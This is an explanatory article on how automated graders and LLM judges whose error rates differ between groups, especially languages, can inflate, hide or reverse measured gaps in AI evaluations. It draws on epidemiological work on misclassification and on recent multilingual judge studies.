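# Unequal errors in automated graders and the group comparisons they distort

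## What an automated grader measures when groups are compared

An automated grader is a model or program that labels or scores the output of an AI system in place of a person. Many graders are themselves large language models, which researchers call "LLM judges" or "autograders". Companies, universities and government institutes use graders to count how often a model solves a problem, refuses a request or gives dangerous instructions. They often then compare the counts, for example to find out whether a model is less safe in Swahili than in English, or whether it invents more facts when the user insists. Such a comparison can go wrong if the grader makes more mistakes, or different mistakes, on one side than on the other, even if its overall accuracy is high.

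### From prompts to a gap

Studies that compare groups this way follow much the same procedure. Researchers collect prompts, sort them into groups, for instance by language, and run a model on every prompt. The grader receives each response, usually with the prompt and some written criteria, and returns a verdict. A response is *positive* if it has the behaviour the researchers are counting, so in a study of unsafe answers, an unsafe answer is a positive. A group's rate is the share of its responses that the grader marks positive, and the *gap* is the difference between two groups' rates.

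*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI safety institute with partners from Japan, Kenya, Canada and elsewhere. The partners translated a set of 699 English prompts into nine other languages, though some languages received only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules). Two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators also labelled responses, and the published rates used the human label wherever it differed from the judge's. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and the rates for other languages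 were generally a little lower than for English.

Many evaluations leave out the human step. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) says researchers commonly report the fraction of responses that the judge marked correct as though it were the fraction that were actually correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also says that raw judge outputs are commonly published with neither a correction nor a confidence interval.

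Automated graders are used mainly because they cost less than human ones. In the joint test, two models answering 699 prompts produce 1,398 responses for a single fully translated language, and checking them all takes a fluent reader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, calls human graders the gold standard for quality, but slow and expensive. Programs that look for fixed patterns are fast and cheap, but they can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Language-model graders can handle large volumes of open-ended text, though their verdicts vary from run to run and they need calibration against people. Automated grading has also spread to "low-resource" languages, those with little text to train on. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), some of the studies that found high correlations between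 model and human judgments had looked only at English.

Researchers check their graders, usually with one summary figure. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, names correlation with human scores and inter-rater agreement as the typical choices. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) adds accuracy and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A good example is *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the prompt. As a judge, GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on 90.8% of the valid cases (kappa 0.857), and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 91.5% (kappa 0.868).

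Those figures are respectable, and the audit was more careful than most. But agreement was lowest for the "covert" prompts, both between the judges and the people and among the people themselves. The 90.8% is an average across all the framings, so it doesn't show how the judge errs in each one. Readers need that information to tell how much worse a model behaves under covert prompts than under the others.

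### Counting the grader's mistakes

To identify a grader's mistakes, researchers need a verdict that they treat as correct, called the *reference label*. Trained people usually supply it, though some studies use a second model, and either source can be wrong. The responses with both a grader label and a reference label form the *validation sample*. Everything that follows comes from sorting that sample into four cells.

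*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Meta in which a judge checked 1,000 responses for policy violations, which count as the positives.

| | Reference label: violation | Reference label: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: violation** | 63 | 133 | 196 |
| **Grader: no violation** | 20 | 784 | 804 |
| **Total** | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The *true rate* is the share of responses that are positive by the reference label, here 83 in 1,000, or 8.3%. The *apparent rate* is the share that the grader labels positive, here 196 in 1,000, or 19.6%. The *signed bias* is the apparent rate minus the true rate, here +11.3 percentage points. It is negative when the grader misses enough violations to push the apparent rate below the true rate.

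*Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive responses that the grader labels positive, here 63 of 83, or 76%. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative responses that it labels negative, here 784 of 917, or 85%. Even at these levels, the apparent violation rate is more than twice the true one, because harmless responses outnumber violations eleven to one. The grader wrongly flags about one harmless response in seven, which produces 133 false positives, more than there are violations in the whole sample.

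*Youden's J* combines the two shares into one number, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For this judge it is 0.61. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A useless one has a J of 0, and Lee and colleagues' extreme case shows why: a grader that calls every response positive has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and its apparent rate is 100% whatever the model did. (A negative J means that the grader does worse than guessing, and one would do better to reverse its verdicts.)

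The more familiar figures are accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference label, 84.7% in the table. A grader that never flagged anything would score 91.7% on the same sample, even though its J would be zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the grader's positives that are truly positive (63 of 196, or 32%). The 784 correct negatives do not affect F1. Both accuracy and F1 change when violations become rarer or more common in the validation sample, even if the grader treats each kind of response exactly as before. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same as long as the violations and the harmless responses in the new sample are about as hard to judge as those in the old one.

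Collot and colleagues compare a second judge with the first. The second catches fewer violations (57%) but raises fewer false alarms (a specificity of 92%). It scores higher on accuracy and F1, but its J is lower, at 0.49 against 0.61. They prefer J because when one judge grades several models with the same error rates, the gap it reports equals the true gap multiplied by J. This argument is sound for gaps, but it depends heavily on the error rates being the same for every model. The second judge is closer on the level of a single rate, at 11.6% against 19.6%, so the better judge depends on whether one is reporting a gap or a single rate.

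### Equal and unequal errors

Epidemiologists have long had names for this condition. They might compare how often a disease occurs in people with and without some exposure, using a diagnosis that is sometimes wrong. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* calls errors in classifying the outcome *nondifferential* if sensitivity and specificity are constant across the exposure categories among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and *differential* otherwise.

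In automated grading, the group corresponds to the exposure and the behaviour to the disease. A grader's error is nondifferential if, in every group, it flags the same share of cases that show the behaviour and clears the same share of cases that don't. If either share differs between groups, the error is differential. Evaluators have an advantage over epidemiologists in that they normally know for certain which group a prompt belongs to, because they assigned it.

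A grader's errors are equal across groups only if its false-alarm rate and its miss rate both match. A grader that makes ten mistakes per hundred responses in each of two languages is equally accurate in both, but its errors are unequal if they are all false alarms in one language and all misses in the other. Such errors can inflate, hide or reverse a gap between the groups.

Collecting more responses does not remove the bias that unequal grader errors introduce into a group comparison. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes random error, which shrinks as a study grows, from systematic error, which would remain even in an infinitely large study. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this distinction to judges that treat two versions of a system differently, where extra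 test tasks make the biased conclusion more precise but do not reduce the bias.

Language is only the most obvious way to form groups. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, compares prompt conditions, such as a neutral request to reconsider an answer and a message insisting that an invented film exists. Fiedler compares two models graded by the same judge, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* compares the old and new versions of a product. Groups could also be formed by topic, dialect or the user's stated identity. The algebra is the same whatever the groups are, and Crayton traces it to epidemiological work from 1954.

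### Three things behind a gap

Suppose a model scores lower in French than in English. It may really do worse in French. The French prompts may be harder or badly translated, so that the model faced a different test. Or the grader may mark French answers differently.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, analyzed a case in which most of the gap came from the second and third causes. They used a standard benchmark of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. The grader was a short program that took the last number after the word for "answer" and compared it with the solution. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points.

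The program followed English number conventions, deleting commas and reading a full stop as a decimal point. A French answer may write two thousand as "2.000", which the program read as 2 and marked wrong. The grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it marked correct, was therefore lower in French. A better extraction rule raised the French score by 10 points, and repairing mistranslated and ambiguous questions added another 8.4. The English score also rose by 2 points, and the final gap was 1.2 points, or three questions. The split between the two causes depends slightly on the order of the repairs. If the questions are repaired first, they account for 8 points and the extraction rule for 10.4. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, the new extraction rule alone raised the Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%, mainly because the model had been writing its answers in Bengali numerals.

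Some gaps remained after both repairs. GPT OSS 20B, another of the smaller models, still scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. Peter and colleagues suggest that weaker models may reason less well across languages, which would be the first cause, a real difference in behaviour. Vij and colleagues also found real differences in safety tests. They attributed over 80% of the mismatches between English and non-English evaluations to differences in what the model wrote, and much less to the subjectivity of human annotators.

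The second cause is common wherever researchers translate a test by machine. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) examined machine translations of five English benchmarks. In one French item, "wrong" had become "faux", which turned a moral judgment into a factual one. Translation errors were associated with accuracy about 6 to 8 percentage points lower in the full analysis, which controlled for whether the model could solve the English original, and about 6 to 11 points lower among items that were solvable in English. The errors lowered absolute scores but mostly left the ranking of models unchanged, so they are more likely to distort comparisons between languages than comparisons between models within one language.

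Even a perfect translation can change what a prompt tests. In Vij and colleagues' study, the annotators of the Cantonese responses judged them by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to elicit copyright infringement, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so the request was harmless by these annotators' standards.

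Better grading cannot fix a problem of that kind. Crayton likewise argues that if one prompt permits the model to play along with a fiction and the other forbids it, correcting the scores will not recover the effect of pressure. Correcting the grader's labels can remove only the distortion from the third cause, because only that cause lies in the grader.

That cause is hard to isolate. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tried to do so by holding everything else constant. They had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical specifications, then tested whether a judge would rank the models in the same order in each language. The rankings were largely consistent for grammar and fluency, but for coherence they report correlations between the rankings of around zero, which they attribute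 to the judge.

The design is sensible, but the result is less certain than it looks. The paper's average coherence scores rank the six models in almost the same order in all three languages, which is hard to reconcile with correlations near zero. Chung and Freienthal also concede that the dialogues may have differed in coherence between languages. They would have needed reference labels in every language to settle the question, but they had labels for only 100 dialogues, all in Estonian.

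## How unequal errors inflate, hide or reverse a gap

A group's apparent rate depends on its true rate as well as on the grader's sensitivity and specificity, because the true rate determines the mix of positive and negative responses the grader judges. The same grader can therefore overstate the rate in one group and understate it in another.

### From error rates to a wrong gap

Take an invented evaluation of 1,000 English responses, 100 of them unsafe, so that the true rate is 10%. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and flags 90 of the 100. It has a specificity of 0.98, so it also flags 2% of the 900 safe responses, which adds 18. Altogether it flags 108 responses, an apparent rate of 10.8%. In general:

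apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) regroups the terms as J × true rate + (1 − specificity), which is a straight line with slope J. The line starts at the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), which is what the grader would report for a model that never misbehaved. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate. Fiedler points out that the formula also holds for a judge that picks the better of two answers, with the win rate in place of the true rate.

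Subtracting the true rate from both sides gives the signed bias:

signed bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

This is simply false alarms minus misses, as a share of all responses. In English the grader raises 18 false alarms and misses 10 unsafe responses, so the signed bias is 8 in 1,000, or +0.8 percentage points. Each group's apparent rate is its true rate plus its signed bias. So if one compares English with a second language, B:

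apparent gap − true gap = signed bias in B − signed bias in English

The identity holds for any grader, however inaccurate, if we accept the reference labels. Crayton notes that evaluators rarely report it for the comparison they care about.

The algebra goes back to Bross, who asked in 1954 how misclassification affects the usual significance tests, which assume that every classification is correct. Categories such as "lived" and "died" are almost never misclassified. But with some diseases, doctors mainly miss real cases, and with others they mainly raise false alarms because another illness mimics the one under study.

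### Inflated, hidden and reversed

The table keeps English as above and varies language B. A positive gap means B is less safe. Pooled accuracy is calculated for an equal number of responses in each language.

| Case | True rate in B | Sensitivity in B | Specificity in B | Apparent rate in B | True gap | Apparent gap | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 10% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 16.0% | 0 | +5.2 | 92.6% |
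| Hidden | 20% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 10.8% | +10 | 0 | 93.2% |
| Reversed | 20% | 0.40 | 0.99 | 8.8% | +10 | −2.0 | 92.2% |
| Equal errors | 20% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 19.6% | +10 | +8.8 | 96.8% |

In the inflated case, the model is equally safe in B and English, but the grader flags one in ten safe B responses as unsafe, so B looks about 50% worse. In the hidden case, the model is twice as unsafe in B as in English, but the grader misses half of the unsafe B responses and raises few false alarms, so the two apparent rates are identical. If the grader misses a few more, B looks safer than English. A reader cannot tell these three cases apart from pooled accuracy alone, and that accuracy is highest in the hidden case.

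One can also split the apparent gap into its sources:

apparent gap = J in English × true gap + difference in sensitivity × true rate in B + difference in false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate in B)

For the inflated case this gives 0 − 2.0 + 7.2 = 5.2 points, and for the hidden case 8.8 − 8.0 − 0.8 = 0. At a true rate of 10%, one point of difference in the false-alarm rate moves the gap nine times as far as one point of difference in sensitivity. Similarly, *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias* found that, with error levels from medical screening, the false-positive rates, and especially the difference between them, caused most of the bias. Sensitivity can still matter more, as in the hidden case, where it is 40 points lower in B and causes nearly all the distortion.

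### When the error rates are equal

The last row of the table gives B the same sensitivity and specificity as English. The two extra terms vanish, and the ten-point gap shrinks by the factor J, here 0.88, to 8.8 points. Epidemiologists have known this result since at least 1956. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), credit it to Rubin and co-workers and draw two reassuring conclusions. The apparent difference is never larger than the true one, and it has the right sign as long as each kind of error affects fewer than half the cases. (It is in fact enough that J is positive.)

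The signed biases are still unequal, at +0.8 points in English and −0.4 in B, because where unsafe responses are more common, the grader has more chances to miss one and fewer chances to raise a false alarm. So equal error rates do not guarantee equal bias, and unequal error rates can produce it. If the grader had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.94 in B, both worse than in English, its apparent rate there would be 20.8%. The apparent gap would then be exactly the true ten points, which is more accurate than the gap with equal error rates. This match is a coincidence and would disappear if the true rates changed.

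Equal errors also reduce statistical power. According to Lawrence and Taylor, Bross found that equal misclassification makes a test less likely to detect a real association but does not make false positives more likely. In the running example, detecting the shrunken gap takes about 30% more responses than detecting the true one would.

### Exceptions to the shrinking rule

The reassuring conclusions have become a rule of thumb that nondifferential error always pulls a result towards zero, so the truth must be at least as large as what the study found. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ*, a recent reply to critics of how researchers measured fluoride exposure, uses the rule fairly carefully. It argues that nondifferential errors "typically" bias an association towards zero, and that the true association may therefore be stronger than the observed one.

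Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) argue in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that the rule holds only under several further conditions. They wrote about errors in the exposure, which here would be the group, but their conditions matter just as much for errors in the outcome.

The error rates must be exactly equal, since even small differences between groups can bias the apparent gap well away from zero. Suppose the true rates are 10% in English and 11% in B, sensitivity is 0.90 in both, and specificity is 0.98 in English but 0.96 in B. Few people would call that grader unfair to B, but it produces an apparent gap of 2.7 points, nearly three times the true gap.

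The rule also assumes two categories, and its comforting features do not carry over to more than two. Gullen and colleagues had not worked out that case, but thought it likely "on intuitive grounds" that the features would survive. Suppose a grader sorts responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and its only mistake, in both languages, is to call 20% of the full answers partial. In English the model refuses 80% of the time, answers partly 10% of the time and answers fully 10% of the time. In B it refuses 60% of the time, answers partly 10% and answers fully 30%. The grader reports a partial-answer rate of 12% in English and 16% in B, a four-point gap where the true rates are equal, even though it treats each kind of response the same way in both languages. If the other two categories are merged into "not partial", the grader's specificity is lower in B, because more of B's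 "not partial" responses are full answers, which it sometimes mislabels.

Using a model to guess people's groups can also distort a gap. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), on language models that infer people's demographic group from their names, explains that each guessed group mixes members of several true groups. This mixing shrinks the gap between two groups, but with more groups it can make a gap smaller or larger. Say the true rates in groups X, Y and Z are 10%, 20% and 60%, and a fifth of the people whom the model places in Y really belong to Z. Y then appears at 28%, and its gap from X is 18 points instead of 10. In Gullen and colleagues' example, with two equally large groups and every error rate at 10%, the apparent gap is 64% of the true one, compared with 80% if the groups are known for certain. Evaluators face the same problem when they sort real conversations by topic or by the user's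 apparent identity.

Dependent errors are another exception. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of people who report both their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire. The counterpart in automated grading is a single model that labels both the topic of a response and its safety. Suppose the model grades 1,000 safe responses about gardening and 1,000 safe responses about weapons, and wrongly marks 50 in each topic as unsafe. It also mislabels the same 50 gardening responses, and no others, as being about weapons. By its labels, 100 of 1,050 weapons responses are unsafe, or 9.5%, and none of the 950 gardening responses are. If the topic and safety errors had been independent, the apparent unsafe rate would have been 5% for both topics.

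Finally, the rule describes the average over many repetitions of a study, so a single published study can still overestimate the gap. Jurek and colleagues simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed, with a true risk ratio of 1.5, a 1% risk among the unexposed, and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 for the exposure. The average estimate was 1.28, as the rule predicts, but 19% of the simulated studies overestimated the ratio and another 9% got the direction wrong. When the risk among the unexposed was 10%, hardly any overestimated it. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, makes the same point about errors in the outcome. In the running example with equal errors, the apparent gap would exceed the true gap of ten points in about 37% of repetitions with 200 responses per language, and in about 5% with 5,000.

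A researcher who suspects that a grader is noisy cannot conclude from that alone that the real gap is larger than the reported one. That conclusion also requires two categories, independent errors, a large sample and evidence that the error rates are the same across groups, and it is usually unclear whether the rates match.

### Ratios and rare behaviour

Many reports give ratios instead of differences: "twice as likely to comply in B". Ratios react differently to the same errors. With equal error rates a difference always shrinks by J, whatever the true rates are, but a ratio shrinks more as the behaviour becomes rarer. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give the formula for the expected ratio:

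apparent ratio = true ratio − (true ratio − 1) / (r × (L − 1) + 1)

Here r is the true rate in the reference group and L is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which for the English grader is 0.90/0.02, or 45. Suppose the model is twice as unsafe in B as in English, and the grader has the same error rates in both languages. If the true English rate is 10%, the measured ratio is 1.81. At 1% it falls to 1.31, and at 0.1% to 1.04. At that lowest rate, the two languages look nearly the same because almost every flag in both is a false alarm.

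Copeland and colleagues plotted this kind of dependence for epidemiologists in 1977. According to CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias*, which explains their figure, a drop of five percentage points in specificity can reduce the observed risk ratio to 1.2 when about 5% of the exposed group develop the disease. The page suggests that a ratio this small would be hard to detect.

If specificity is perfect and sensitivity is equal across groups, sensitivity cancels in the ratio of the groups' rates, so the ratio is right even though both rates are too low. But small departures from either condition can bias the ratio. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations with odds ratios, which compare odds instead of rates. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity, the estimates were 1 to 3% too high. With specificity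 at 0.99, they were 8 to 38% too high, depending on the scenario, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was. When sensitivity was unequal, the direction of the error depended on which group had the higher sensitivity. The estimate was 9% too high with sensitivity at 0.975 in the vaccinated and 0.925 in the unvaccinated, and 4% too low with those values swapped.

Safety evaluations often count very rare behaviour, and even an excellent grader can then create a large false gap between groups. Suppose that one response in a thousand is unsafe in both English and B, and that the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 in both. Among a million English responses, it catches 900 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. With a specificity of 99.9%, it also flags 999 safe ones, for a total of 1,899. If its specificity in B is 0.1 percentage points lower, at 99.8%, it flags 1,998 safe responses there, for a total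 of 2,898. B then appears 53% more unsafe than English, although the true rates are equal.

Equal errors can also create differences between ratios. Greenland's *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) shows that both biased and unbiased misclassification tend to distort how much an association varies between subgroups. Greenland studied errors in the exposure, but errors in the outcome cause the same problem for ratios. Suppose the model's unsafe rate in language B is twice its English rate on two topics, and the English rate is 10% on the first and 1% on the second. The apparent ratios are then 1.81 and 1.31, and a researcher could easily conclude that the language matters more for the first topic.

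VanderWeele and Li (2018) derive a limit on how far differential error can distort a ratio. When the apparent ratio is above 1, the true ratio is at least the apparent ratio divided by either the ratio of the groups' sensitivities or the ratio of their false-alarm rates, whichever is larger. If B appears three times as unsafe, and neither its sensitivity nor its false-alarm rate is more than 1.5 times the English one, the true ratio is at least 2. The limit is weakest where false alarms are rare, because small rates easily differ by a large factor. In the inflated case, the false-alarm rate is five times higher in B, so the limit shows only that the true ratio is at least 0.3.

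### One threshold, two scales

Many graders return a score, and the researchers count every response above some cut-off as positive. Bross described an earlier equivalent, a mental health survey that counted people above a critical point on a questionnaire scale as having a problem, and warned of appreciable errors in both directions. Collot and colleagues explain that each cut-off gives one pair of sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

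If the grader's scores run higher or lower in one language, as sometimes happens, a shared cut-off gives each language a different sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that in English the scores of safe and of unsafe responses each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the cut-off gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. If every score in language B is higher by half a standard deviation, sensitivity there rises to 0.96, specificity falls to 0.94, and a true unsafe rate of 10% appears as 15.0%. If the scores are lower by the same amount, it appears as 8.3%. In all three cases a random unsafe response outscores a random safe one from the same language 99% of the time, so checking how well the grader ranks responses within each language would not reveal the problem.

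A cut-off can make errors unequal even when the scale has not moved. IARC and Jurek and colleagues both warn that cutting a continuous exposure into categories can turn nondifferential error into differential error, and the same applies to outcomes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 20% of borderline safe responses in any language and never flags a clearly safe one. If 10% of the safe responses in English are borderline and 50% are in B, specificity is 0.98 in English and 0.90 in B. These are the same specificities as in the inflated case, even though the grader is equally likely to flag a given response in either language.

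Mixed pipelines have the same weakness. Crayton examines a system in which fixed rules score most responses and a language model scores the ambiguous ones. A group's signed bias is then the average of the two routes' biases, weighted by the share of its responses that take each route. If the bias is +1 point under the rules and +10 under the model, a group with 10% of its responses scored by the model has a bias of +1.9 points, and a group with 50% has a bias of +5.5. A gap of 3.6 points appears even though each route has the same bias for both groups.

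### How wrong can the gap be?

Researchers who know only how often the grader disagrees with the reference labels in each group can still limit how far off the measured gap could be. A group's signed bias is its false alarms minus its misses, and its disagreement rate is its false alarms plus its misses, both as a share of the group's responses. The signed bias therefore cannot exceed the disagreement rate in either direction, and the gap cannot be off by more than the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates.

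In the hidden case, the grader disagrees with the reference on 2.8% of English responses and 10.8% of responses in B. The measured gap can be off by at most the sum of these rates, 13.6 points, and it is off by 10. When the two groups are the same size, this limit is twice their pooled disagreement rate, so the gap can be off by up to 4 points at a pooled accuracy of 98% and up to 30 points at 85%.

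Real errors can distort a gap by close to the limit. In one audit, Crayton compared the automatic pipeline's labels with reference labels from a second model, Mistral Large 3, on 48 responses from each of six prompt conditions. In the "Spontaneous" condition, the pipeline raised seven false alarms and missed no positives, so its signed bias and its disagreement rate were both 14.6%. In "Soft cue", it raised one false alarm and missed three positives, for a bias of −4.2 points and a disagreement rate of 8.3%. The gap between the two conditions was 54.2 points by the pipeline's labels and 35.4 by the reference labels. The difference is 18.8 points, and the limit is 22.9, the sum of the two disagreement rates. The pipeline missed no positives in four of the six conditions, so its bias in those four equalled its disagreement rate, which is the largest the bias can be.

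The error in a gap between two groups can't exceed the sum of the disagreement rates in those two groups, but a rate pooled across other groups doesn't give a reliable limit. Across all six conditions, the two sets of labels differed on 22 of 288 responses, or 7.6%. Doubling that rate gives 15.3 points, which is less than the error that occurred. These figures are exact for the audited responses, but with 48 responses per condition they are only rough estimates of how the pipeline behaves in general.

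## Where graders have been found to err unequally

Most of the direct evidence concerns language, because researchers can compare languages with a simple experiment that requires no labels. They translate one set of answers into many languages and give every version to the same grader. If the translations preserve the quality of the answers, the true gap between any two languages is zero, and any gap in the verdicts comes from the grader. If the grader accepts an answer in Hindi and rejects it in English, one of those verdicts is wrong, but researchers need a reference label to know which. The experiment also can't detect errors that are the same in every language. A grader that accepts every answer is perfectly consistent, but its Youden's J is zero because it doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

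### One cut-off in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on a benchmark that pairs each instruction with a better and a worse response, in English and in human translations into 22 other languages. They asked four language models to score responses from 1 to 5. They also used four reward models, which developers train to predict the responses people prefer, and which score on an open-ended scale. The team scored only the worse response in each pair, because those scores varied more.

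The prompted judges gave the Hindi versions an average of 3.71, the English ones 3.25 and the Italian ones 3.20. The reward models scored English lowest and Greek highest. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher (the rank correlation was −0.81 for the reward models), even though models usually understand such languages less well. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

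A half-point difference in score matters when responses are counted as passing or failing at a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues set a single cut-off at the median score across all languages and compared the share of responses that passed in each. Among the reward models, the gap between the most and least leniently graded languages ranged from 20 percentage points on reasoning tasks to 43 on difficult chat tasks. On the safety tasks, one reward model passed 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One response that accepted the premise of the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

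Such gaps in acceptance look about as large as they can when the cut-off is the median, because scores are usually densest there and a shift in scores moves many responses across it. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of one standard deviation raises acceptance from 50% to 84% at the median, a gap of 34 points. At a stricter cut-off that only 5% of responses pass, the same shift raises acceptance to 26%, a gap of 21 points.

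Researchers normally validate these graders by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. The reward model in the Ukrainian example did well on this test, at 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But the test can't detect an offset that the grader adds to every score in one language, because both responses in a pair are in the same language and the offset cancels out.

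The paper's summary cites a 43-point gap in acceptance rates alongside pairwise accuracy above 90%, which makes the graders look slightly more accurate than they are. The gap comes from the difficult chat tasks, while the published accuracy figures cover ordinary chat and safety, where the four reward models average between 83% and 91%. The paper's argument still holds, because acceptance rates differ by up to 34 points even where pairwise accuracy exceeds 95%.

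An obvious remedy is a separate cut-off for each language. Subtracting each language's average offset is equivalent, and it reduced the average gap from 33.4 points to 11.6. But a filter then has to identify the language of every text. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English sentences, a standard language-identification tool labelled 44% of the mixed texts as English. The English cut-off was the lower of the two, and 75% of the texts passed it instead of the intended 50%.

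Evaluators are less exposed to this trick because they assign the languages themselves. But equalizing the average scores across languages works here only because every language contains the same responses. In an ordinary evaluation, the model writes different responses in each language, so equalizing the averages would erase any real gap along with the false one.

### Verdicts on translated answers

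Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges the reference answers from datasets of question answering, school mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue, covering 25 languages in total. Every answer was correct, so every rejection was an error, and the share a judge accepted is its sensitivity, with "correct" as the positive class. They measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. They reported an average of about 0.3, but the values in their results table average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

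A low kappa need not mean a large gap between languages. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the question-answering references, with a kappa of only 0.14. When nearly every verdict is "correct", the verdicts in two languages match about 95% of the time by chance, and this kappa corresponds to actual agreement of about 96%. The few rejections mostly fell on different questions in different languages. If they were about equally frequent in each language, the judge would be about equally sensitive in every language and would not distort comparisons between them. GPT-4o had the study's highest kappa, 0.54, on summaries, where it rejected a third of the correct answers.

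The kappas do indicate which languages to check for errors. Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages such as Spanish and German, and kappa fell as low as 0.002 for Telugu on mathematics. Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved consistency. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32. A majority vote of three open models was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but it beat the best of them on only two of the five tasks for yes/no verdicts, and on none for grades.

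In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) studied safety verdicts without reference labels. GPT-4o-mini answered 56 queries about violence, crime and similar harms, and 300 that asked for advice in regulated fields or for an automated decision, such as an estimate of someone's credit score. The team machine-translated everything into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and asked six judges whether each response was safe. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

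On violence and similar harms, each judge's safety verdicts matched across languages in 85% to 97% of comparisons, with an alpha between 0.37 and 0.80. On advice and decisions, alpha was lower for every judge for which it could be calculated, between 0.09 and 0.58. It could not be calculated for GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the responses, because that judge gave every response the same safety verdict in every language.

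The choice of judge mattered more than the language. On advice and decisions, different judges gave the same safety verdict 74% to 79% of the time within any one language. Each judge agreed with itself across languages more often than that.

### Choosing between two answers

Many evaluations ask a judge to pick the better of two answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages. Seven judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, both in the same language. They were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Some of these errors must come from guessing where a judge lacked knowledge of the subject, but errors distort the measured gap between groups whatever their cause.

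The team then showed the judges an English answer beside one in another language, with instructions to ignore the language. They defined the preference for English as

accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, still favoured English almost everywhere, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always favoured the other language.

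*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found that all four judges it tested were most accurate in English, by 1.6 to 6.0 points, though it found no general preference for English. The judges graded 419 pairs of responses, each with an objective label for the response that follows the instruction better. They also graded versions of each pair that a language model had rewritten in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English. The judges changed 10.7% to 14.4% of their verdicts when the language changed.

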